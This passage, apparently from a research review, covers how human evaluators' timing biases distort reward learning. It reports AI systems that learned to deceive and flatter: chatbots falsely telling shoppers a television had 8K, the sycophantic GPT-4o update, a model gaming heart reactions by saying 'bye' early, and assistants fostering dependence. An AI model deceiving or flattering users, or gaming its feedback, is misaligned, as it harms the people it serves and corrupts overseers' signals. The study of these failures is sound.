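| Memory, equal weights | 24 | 39 | 71 | 86 | 69 | 73 |
| Memory, learned weights | 49 | 50 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 78 |

For comparison, agents trained on the true task reward scored 59, 84 and 79.

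The large advantage in the mazes is poor evidence that people weight time unevenly. Learned weights helped about as much when the labels came from a program that weights every step equally, so most of the improvement there must have another cause. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history gives the agent a more helpful reward.

The walking and hopping tasks look more promising, because the model with learned weights beat the memoryless one by 21 points with human labels and by less than one point with simulated labels. But most of the 21-point gap comes from one of the four datasets, where the memoryless model scored 12, with a standard deviation of 30 across training runs, and the model with learned weights scored 85. That model also has memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of memory.

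In the examples that Kim and colleagues show, the learned weights rise sharply when a robot turns towards the goal or flips over. This looks more like attention to important events than like recency. The instructions may have contributed, since Kim and colleagues told evaluators to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. For the walking robot, the instructions also mentioned being "about to fall", which evaluators could judge only by predicting what would happen next.

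The weights help to explain the labels, but the agent never receives them. At each step, Kim and colleagues give the network the latest 100 steps and use its unweighted reward for the most recent one as the agent's reward. If the network has captured an evaluator's recency bias in the weights, leaving them out removes it. If some of the bias is in the rewards themselves, every step after the first hundred still gets the same advantage, because the network always scores it as the last step in its window. This could correct for the bias, though Kim and colleagues don't present it that way.

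Memory in the reward also helps when evaluators are unbiased. A one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons, but an agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn it. A memoryless reward can't count rotations because the robot is in the same position halfway through each flip.

### Labelling only selected moments

*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the peak-end rule to reduce the effort of labelling emotions in recordings of video game play. Normally, players rewatch their whole session and mark how their emotions changed. PREFAB predicts the course of a player's emotions, asks for labels only around the points where the emotions seem to change most sharply, and interpolates the rest. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced mental and physical workload and raised people's confidence in their labels without lowering the labels' quality.

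The method concerns emotion in games, and Moon and colleagues did not use it to train agents. If designers applied it to reward learning, they would build the peak-end weighting into the data before any evaluator had made a judgment. If an agent did slow, steady damage between two dramatic moments, the training data for that period would be an interpolated guess. The peak-end rule doesn't imply that the moments in between are unimportant, or that someone can infer them from the peaks.

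Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. People could stop the arm whenever they chose and show it a better movement. Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into comparisons. They treated the demonstrated movement as better than the one the robot had planned, and used the timing of the interruption to make further comparisons between the steps before it.

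Wang and Fitzgerald tried two assumptions about those earlier steps. One was that the person's opinion of the robot falls steadily until they step in. The other, inspired by the peak-end rule, was that it rises to a peak and then drops. Assuming a steady decline worked better for both inferring the person's goal and predicting when they would intervene. The peak-end rule describes how people combine moments in a summary, not how their opinion changes from one moment to the next, so this result doesn't count against it.

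For the predictions, Wang and Fitzgerald used the learned values from the last ten seconds and tested four decay factors, which shrink older values in the same way as b:

| Decay factor per tenth of a second | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 (no decay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error with steady decline (seconds) | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

Most of the models did best, or close to best, with no decay. At a factor of 0.7, a value from one second earlier keeps only 3 percent of its size, so with that factor the forecasting program was losing useful information about events more than a second old. The factor describes the program and isn't an estimate of the supervisor's memory. Old values could help predict an interruption because people's dissatisfaction builds up over several seconds, or because the robot's earlier movement shows where it is heading.

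### Peaks that come from the learning algorithm

An agent can overvalue peaks even if its rewards are correct. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) gave a small neural network a choice between two ten-step paths. One path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and 0 at the rest. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the steady path has a discounted return of 16.05 and the peaked one 12.81, but under some settings the network valued the peaked path more highly.

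The settings involve eligibility traces, which pass the prediction error at one step back to earlier steps. As in COACH, a factor λ controls how far back the effect reaches. The mistake appeared when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5. Veselý and colleagues explain that a large reward produces a large error, which causes a large change to the network. Because the network uses the same connections for many states, that one change can outweigh many small ones. The mistake disappeared when they replaced plain gradient descent with RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large updates.

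The published training objective suggests another possible cause. It multiplies the error at each step by λ raised to the number of steps already taken. At λ = 0.3, the third step has a weight of 0.09 and the tenth a weight of 0.00002, so the network may barely learn the late rewards. If it had learned only the first four rewards on each path, it would value the peaked path at 9.0 and the steady one at 7.4. With a much smaller λ, it would also fail to learn the peak, and with a larger one it would learn enough of the steady path to choose correctly. This would explain why the mistake occurs only at intermediate values of λ. However, RMSprop enlarges updates that are consistently small, so it could help the network learn the late rewards.

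In that case, the peak is preferred because it comes early, not because it is large. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help decide between the explanations. The preference should remain if large rewards disrupt the network, but disappear if the network gives late steps too little weight.

Either explanation complicates the diagnosis of a misbehaving agent. If an agent trained on human judgments pursues occasional spectacular successes and neglects steady work, the evaluators may have overweighted peaks, or they may have judged correctly and the learning algorithm may have introduced the bias. Better instructions for evaluators would help only in the first case. To distinguish the two, a designer could add up the learned rewards along a steady episode and a peaked one, without training an agent. If the better episode has the higher total, the fault is probably in the learning algorithm.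 The designer could check further by running the same algorithm on a hand-written reward.

The effect may be uncommon in practice. The network had only 16 hidden units, and many reward-learning systems already use training methods that rescale updates, such as the variants of Adam that Lee et al. and Kim et al. used to train their reward models.

### Side-by-side videos

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, tried to reduce the bias when collecting judgments. They showed 62 people pairs of short videos side by side, looped and with no time limit, so that people could review every part many times. They hoped this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect", but do not claim to have found that it did.

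Playing both videos at once removes any bias toward the one seen more recently. Looping them may also reduce the effect of fading memory. If people decide at random points in the loop, the moment they saw most recently will be the end of the episode for some and the middle for others, so the extra weight it gets will average out, much as it does with clips cut at random. Looping helps less if people wait for the end of a loop before answering.

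Looping a video is less likely to help if forgetting isn't the cause of the overweighting. For example, people overweighted a president's last year even while looking at a graph of all four years. Looping also doesn't make a dramatic moment less memorable.

A designer could test the remedy by starting the loop at a random point in the episode, with captions marking the true beginning and end. If evaluators give extra weight to whatever they saw last, the cause is probably memory, and varying the starting point will spread that extra weight across the episode. If they still favour the marked ending, they are responding to what it means as an ending, and replaying the video won't change that.

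Even without a memory bias, judgments of whole episodes are hard to divide among the steps. Bewley and Lecue gave each step an equal share of its episode's estimated quality. In a maze where the agent had to avoid lava and reach food, their model, which was learned from human judgments, gave a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze. Agents travelled there and stopped before they reached the food. Most of the judged episodes that reached the upper third had also reached the food, so the judgments contained little evidence that the last few steps mattered.

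### Reproducing the bias or correcting it

If a reward model learns that evaluators give more weight to endings, the designer has to decide whether the agent should too. Early and colleagues raise this question and leave it to others, but they argue that the model should include the bias either way. A model that represents the bias separately at least lets the designer choose, whereas an equal-weight model mixes the bias into the rewards.

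One of their examples is a travel planner that learns from customers' star ratings and spends more of the budget on the moments that customers will remember. Some travellers might want this, since the memory lasts longer than the holiday. The case for optimising what evaluators remember is weaker when the evaluator is only watching. If a robot works carelessly for an hour and finishes well, the evaluator enjoys the ending, but other people may have to live with the damage.

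Correcting evaluators' time weighting sometimes brings it closer to what they intended. The voters in Healy and Lenz's research, for example, meant to weight all four years of a presidency about equally. But for some tasks the ending is what matters, as when someone hires a robot to tidy a room and cares only about how the room looks afterwards. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state is in the evaluator's mind or in the environment. The designer therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a heavy weight on the ending is a bias or a requirement of the task, and has to either ask the evaluators or make that judgment independently.

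Correction also requires a good estimate of b. In the whole-episode derivation, a designer could divide each learned reward by b^(T−t) to recover uₜ. Suppose the designer uses 0.81 but the evaluators' true recency factor is 0.95, close to the estimate for allocator participants who knew from the start that they would have to choose. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps later would then count only 18 percent as much as one now. Without the correction, it would have counted 1.5 times as much. The correction would therefore leave the agent further from equal weights than the bias did, with too little weight on later rewards.

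Even a perfect estimate can't restore information that the labels barely contain. With b = 0.81, the first step of a 50-step episode has about 1/30,000 of the weight of the last. Dividing by that weight would multiply any error in the learned reward by about 30,000. To learn what evaluators think of the early steps, the designer would have to show those steps as separate clips, and the evaluators would then judge them without seeing what they led to.

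## Advice rated before and after its consequences

An evaluator who watches a whole episode can still judge it too soon. A conversation with a shopping chatbot ends when the customer decides what to buy, but the value of the advice depends on the product that arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots trained on immediate ratings with chatbots trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Those trained on immediate ratings earned nearly perfect scores, but their simulated customers ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

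### A forecast that the advice can inflate

A customer who rates a chatbot conversation right after it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out. People who compare short clips also seem to guess what comes next, but the customer's guess is based mostly on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot overpraises a television, the customer expects more and gives a higher rating, although the television is no better.

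Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing advice. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). Let U(s) be how well the customer will fare in that state, given what they decide to do after the chat. The foresight value is the result the customer expects once the chat is over:

foresight value = Σ P(s, in the customer's opinion after the chat) × U(s)

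The hindsight value replaces the customer's opinion with the probabilities of a simulator that has not read the chat:

hindsight value = Σ P(s, in a simulator without the chat) × U(s)

The chat influences what the customer buys, so it affects U(s) in both formulas. It also affects the probabilities in the foresight value, so the chatbot can raise its rating without improving the purchase.

In one test conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

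The study's utility scale puts numbers on this. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1. Suppose the customer believes the false claim and buys the cheaper of the two televisions. They expect a utility of 1 and get −1. After the honest reply they buy nothing and get 0. If an evaluator compares the two chats by these values, the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

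| Time of the judgment | Value of the false reply | Value of the honest reply | Chance of preferring the false reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| After the outcome | −1 | 0 | 27% |

### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table of features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It talked to two chatbots, made its choices and picked the service it preferred. It gave this preference either immediately or after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training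 and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 scenarios.

They also compared two training methods. PPO uses a reward model, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. The shopping results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Method | Timing of feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
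| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Satisfaction rose while utility fell as training on immediate feedback continued. The same happened with restaurant and course advice.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

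In a follow-up, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what the immediate-feedback models had learned to say. They asked about a feature of the cheapest product and varied what the chatbot knew, with equal numbers of scenarios in each row of this table:

| Chatbot's information about the feature | Said it was present, before training | Said it was present, after training |
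|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot's own information confirmed 73 percent of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it confirmed 39 percent, barely above the 33 percent a customer could have assumed without asking. The model's internal estimates, which the researchers read from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed less than its claims did, so the drop came mostly from claims that no longer matched those estimates.

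The utility loss associated with true but misleading statements rose from 0.49 points before training to 0.89 afterwards, which was larger than the loss associated with unsupported claims. A fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately might pass such statements, but a hindsight rating would still reflect the disappointing purchase.

### Two hundred human shoppers

To check that the difference did not depend on simulated customers, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with or without hindsight. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service at that point. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, which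 gave the "regret rate" below. (This is a different meaning of regret from the shortfall used to model clip comparisons.)

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A designer with only the early ratings could not have told the chatbots apart, because their average early ratings differed by 0.05 points while individual ratings varied by about a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the early ratings had no significant correlation with utility.

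This is good evidence that people can fail to notice bad advice until they see its result. It is weaker evidence about how they would react in a real shop, because participants were given a requirement rather than choosing their own, spent none of their own money, and saw the outcome as a message on a screen in a study that took about five minutes.

### Why this is not recency weighting

Participants rated the same conversation twice within minutes, so memory is an unlikely cause of the change. The difference was that buyers knew what they had bought when they gave the second rating. In the first rating, the real outcome had a time weight of zero because it had not happened yet, so buyers relied on a forecast. Once they had seen the outcome, recency weighting would have given it the most weight.

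No value of the recency factor b describes this. A discount rate does not describe it either, because the customers need not be impatient. In fact, a chatbot can gain more by misdescribing the future to customers who care more about it. Suppose the television in the 8K example arrives after three days and the customer has a discount factor of 0.5 per day. The false promise is then worth 0.5³ = 0.125 to them at the time of the chat, and the chance that they prefer the false reply falls from 73 to 53 percent. With a discount factor of 0.95, the chance is 70 percent.

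Asking evaluators to think about the long term doesn't solve the problem. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked advice once by what the person would most want to hear now and once by what would help them make progress. The second ranking may well favour franker advice, but it is still a prediction, because the raters never saw what happened to the people being advised.

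A designer also can't correct the ratings afterwards. Dividing by a moment's weight can in principle undo recency weighting, but a rating given before the consequences gives them zero weight, so the designer has to get information about the outcome from another source.

Showing evaluators the outcome may bring recency weighting back. The outcome becomes the last thing they see, so an evaluator who favours endings may let it outweigh everything else and blame an honest chatbot for a customer's unlucky gamble. Averaging over many simulated purchases would remove much of the luck, but not the extra weight on the ending.

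### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated outcomes are useful only if their errors do less damage than the customers' errors. Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution but the simulator wrongly gives it that feature with probability e. If the customer buys it as the cheapest suitable option, its average simulated utility is

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

With e = 0.2 this is −0.6, so the false recommendation still scores well below an honest reply that leads to no purchase. It scores higher only if e is above one half. By the same formula, a customer who believes the claim with probability c expects 2c − 1. The chatbot can raise c by sounding confident, but it can't change e if the simulator never reads the chat.

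The results fit this argument. PPO training with hindsight produced a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B served as its own simulator and 0.18 when a larger, more accurate model did, compared with −0.71 from immediate feedback.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors. It could still exploit errors that follow a pattern. If the simulator wrongly gave 8K resolution to every television of one brand, training would reward the chatbot for recommending that brand, even though the simulator's independence from the chat stops the chatbot from creating such an error.

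Missing information causes a similar problem even when the simulator is accurate. In another test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at 950 and 770 dollars, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the 950-dollar model, and the customer bought it. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81. In training, a customer in this position would learn that the racks were adjustable but nothing about the other dishwasher, so they would have no reason to complain about paying 180 dollars more. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the full information, but that is rarely available outside a simulation.

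### How far to trust simulated judges

A language model produced all the comparisons used for training. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. It also matched 95 percent of their actions. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but the true agreement rate could still be about 70 percent, and a majority vote doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

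Later studies of customer-service simulations give more reason for caution, although they did not test hindsight training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found the simulated users too cooperative and too generous. One model's overall ratings were too high by 18 percent of the scale. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

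An overly trusting simulated customer would exaggerate the harm from immediate feedback, and one too easily pleased would forgive bad outcomes and weaken the correction. The study with 200 people shows that real people also fall for the false claims. It does not establish that simulated judges would work as well for advice that people react to in more varied ways.

### Outcomes that take longer

Whether a television has a certain feature takes one step to find out. For longer tasks, Liang and colleagues calculate how much a comparison could still change if the evaluator has seen N steps of the aftermath. The most that the unseen remainder can contribute to the difference between two courses of action is

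γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Ordinary immediate feedback corresponds to N = 0. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 at N = 0 to 3.1 after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 99 to 90 after ten steps and is still 36 after a hundred. The simulation therefore has to run for several effective horizons before the remainder becomes negligible, assuming the simulated steps are accurate.

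Nobody appears to have independently repeated the training experiment, but other researchers have studied advice with real consequences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their chats with AI assistants. It asked again when an email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Participants rated 71 chats both times, with an average of 44 hours between ratings. Trust changed in 40 of these chats and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

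The fall in trust was the only statistically significant result among the five qualities tested, and only barely so (p = 0.045). The researchers can't rule out hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome think they should have seen it coming. Being asked repeatedly also made one participant more critical of the assistant. Participants had more information when they gave the later ratings, but those ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

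Personal advice is even harder to rate, because there is no answer key to check it against. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of the personal-problem group said they had followed the advice. That group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the chat, but no different at the follow-up. Immediate reactions can therefore be too negative as well as too positive.

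People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who did not. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group, and more motivated people may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Training an assistant on these later ratings could therefore reward it for improvements that would have happened anyway. Unlike the customer with the wrong television, who knows what went wrong, someone who changed jobs on a chatbot's advice can't see how the old job would have turned out.

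## Chat assistants trained on users' immediate reactions

The participants in the shopping study at least found out whether they had bought the right product. People who ask a chat assistant everyday questions rarely report back. Some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside a reply, often before they act on it, and the developer doesn't learn what happened next. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

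### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update changed how the company used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

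A new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the existing rewards give an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the thumbs reward has weight w, the flattering reply scores higher when

0.8 + 0.7w > 1.0 + 0.3w

which holds for any w above 0.5.

Before launch, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process included no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease. It completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took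 about a day.

### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests found and when it reversed the update, but it is less certain about the cause. It calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". It has not published an experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious way to measure that reward's effect.

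Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a firmer conclusion in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they also report that the late-March version OpenAI went back to was too sycophantic. If the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in April, it can't explain that earlier flattery.

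The use of thumbs data may not have been entirely new. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes it as a normal part of how the company trains its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood OpenAI's later account to mean that this was the first time it had added a reward based on such data. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's two accounts could both be true if it had previously used the data in some other way.

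In its 29 April account, OpenAI also attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Complaints arrived within two days, so people didn't need months of use to notice the problem. Four employees also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial preferred the sycophantic version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI therefore had a measure that covered more than a single reply, and the sycophantic version did better on it, as it had on immediate reactions.

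A larger study casts some doubt on the idea that people generally reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. When the two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in two datasets and 52 percent in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. However, for mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between models, but trailed slightly in a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

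Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59 percent preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. An agent that maximises reward will always choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies, although people chose it only 59 percent of the time.

### Harmful conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated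 the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

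Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. But users may have liked something other than the harmful part, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

The evidence of later regret is limited because the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. In the rated sample, conversations with signs of such actions got fewer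 thumbs-up than average, as would be expected, because those signs often included the regret itself.

People who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, mostly still held them, and conversations with signs of such beliefs had above-average ratings. If asked again a month later, these users might give another thumbs-up. A later rating corrects an earlier one only if the person has since found out what went wrong.

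Training on human preferences does not necessarily reproduce these ratings. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it did little to filter them out.

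### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

One alternative is to reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations:

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

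Task success measures how well the final result matches a reference answer. The coefficient λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

One simulated user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code immediately but guessed several requirements wrongly, and another asked what the user needed. A judge that scored only the immediate reply rated the code higher. The conversation-level reward was higher for the question because it led to a working program.

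Wu and colleagues compared a small model trained this way with the original model and with a version instructed to ask questions:

| Result in simulated conversations | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

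The reported average improvement of 18.5 percent is relative to the middle column, so the absolute gains are only two to four points. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with one of the three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. Participants rated the conversation every three turns. Between turns six and nine, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of CollabLLM rose, so a developer who collected only early ratings would have underestimated the difference.

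The trained model also asked more unnecessary clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear ones directly, compared with 90 percent for the original.

This method counts several replies instead of one, but still gives zero weight to everything after the conversation. In practice the simulation covers only the next few turns, and Wu and colleagues found that two turns were a good compromise between benefit and computation. The method also needs a reference answer, which exists for a maths problem but not for the question of whether to leave a partner. Without the task-success term, the score would depend on engagement and length. The length penalty stops growing at 1, so a sufficiently long conversation could become longer without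 further penalty.

### Asking users later

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback, weighting long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. The most direct way is to survey users after days or weeks. No laboratory appears to have published results from training an assistant on such surveys, but a four-week experiment suggests what they might add.

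In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it every weekday and rated each conversation. In the first session, the warmer versions scored 11 points higher than the colder ones for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, and it averaged 7.4 over the month. A developer who relied on first impressions would still have chosen the warmer versions, but would have overestimated their average lead by about half.

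A survey about the assistant can also miss effects on the rest of a person's life. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people assigned to a sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those assigned to a neutral one. The difference is small. When the researchers let people choose an assistant, the sycophantic one was the most popular. Its users might rate it highly and blame their friends for any drop in their social satisfaction.

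It is even harder to divide a survey score among replies than to divide a judgment of one episode among its steps. If someone has 20 conversations of ten replies each in a month, a single score for that month covers 200 replies. People who gave up on the assistant may also not answer the survey.

### Why retention can reward dependence

Retention, the share of users who come back, can be measured without surveys. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models for the Chai chatbot platform that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would accept a reply without asking for another. The researchers measured retention over thirty days to test chatbots that used these models.

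Thirty days is much longer than one reply, but people return for different reasons. Suppose assistant A solves people's problems, so they come back twice a week with new ones. Assistant B makes them doubt their own judgment, so they come back every day. B leads by five visits in the first week and gains five more in every later week. Measuring for longer only increases its lead, and discounting doesn't change the order, because 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … is positive for every discount factor γ. A longer period corrects the reward only if the measured quantity eventually becomes lower for the worse option, as satisfaction did in the shopping study.

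Kirk and colleagues found signs that people can want to keep using a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. Over the four weeks, 23 percent of participants became more distressed about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. A developer who measured retention would count these people as successes. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern of rising distress and falling enjoyment. The warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

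OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable interpretation for many users. In October 2025, after some users had complained that a safer model was colder, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. However, a developer can't tell from a count of daily users how many return for help and how many return out of dependence.

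### The case for immediate ratings

Immediate ratings are easy to collect in large numbers and carry some information about later behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, among users of Meta's assistant, a 10-percentage-point higher share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. These associations are modest. If 30 percent of users normally stay, 8 percent higher odds would mean that 31.6 percent stay.

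Some judgments also barely change with time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the warmer and colder chatbots about equally helpful throughout the month, even as the chatbots' appeal changed. In the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, people reported the same level of trust at both ratings in 31 of 71 chats. OpenAI also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

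But a signal that predicts later behaviour can stop predicting it once a model is trained on that signal. Han and colleagues trained models to earn heart reactions, and the most strongly trained version received 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the share of the model's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. The model sometimes said it in the middle of a conversation. Users who gave more hearts were originally more likely to keep using the assistant, but a model that earns hearts by ending conversations early gives them no reason to keep using it.

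Immediate and later ratings may suit different decisions. Suppose immediate ratings overstate one model's advantage over another by 0.1 standard deviations. Collecting more clicks won't reduce that error. An unbiased later survey with n answers per model estimates the difference with a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, which falls to 0.1 at n = 200. If the respondents are representative, a few hundred later answers could therefore be a better basis for choosing which model to launch than a million clicks. Clicks are much harder to replace in training, which needs a signal for each reply.

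### Feedback and sycophancy tests in 2026

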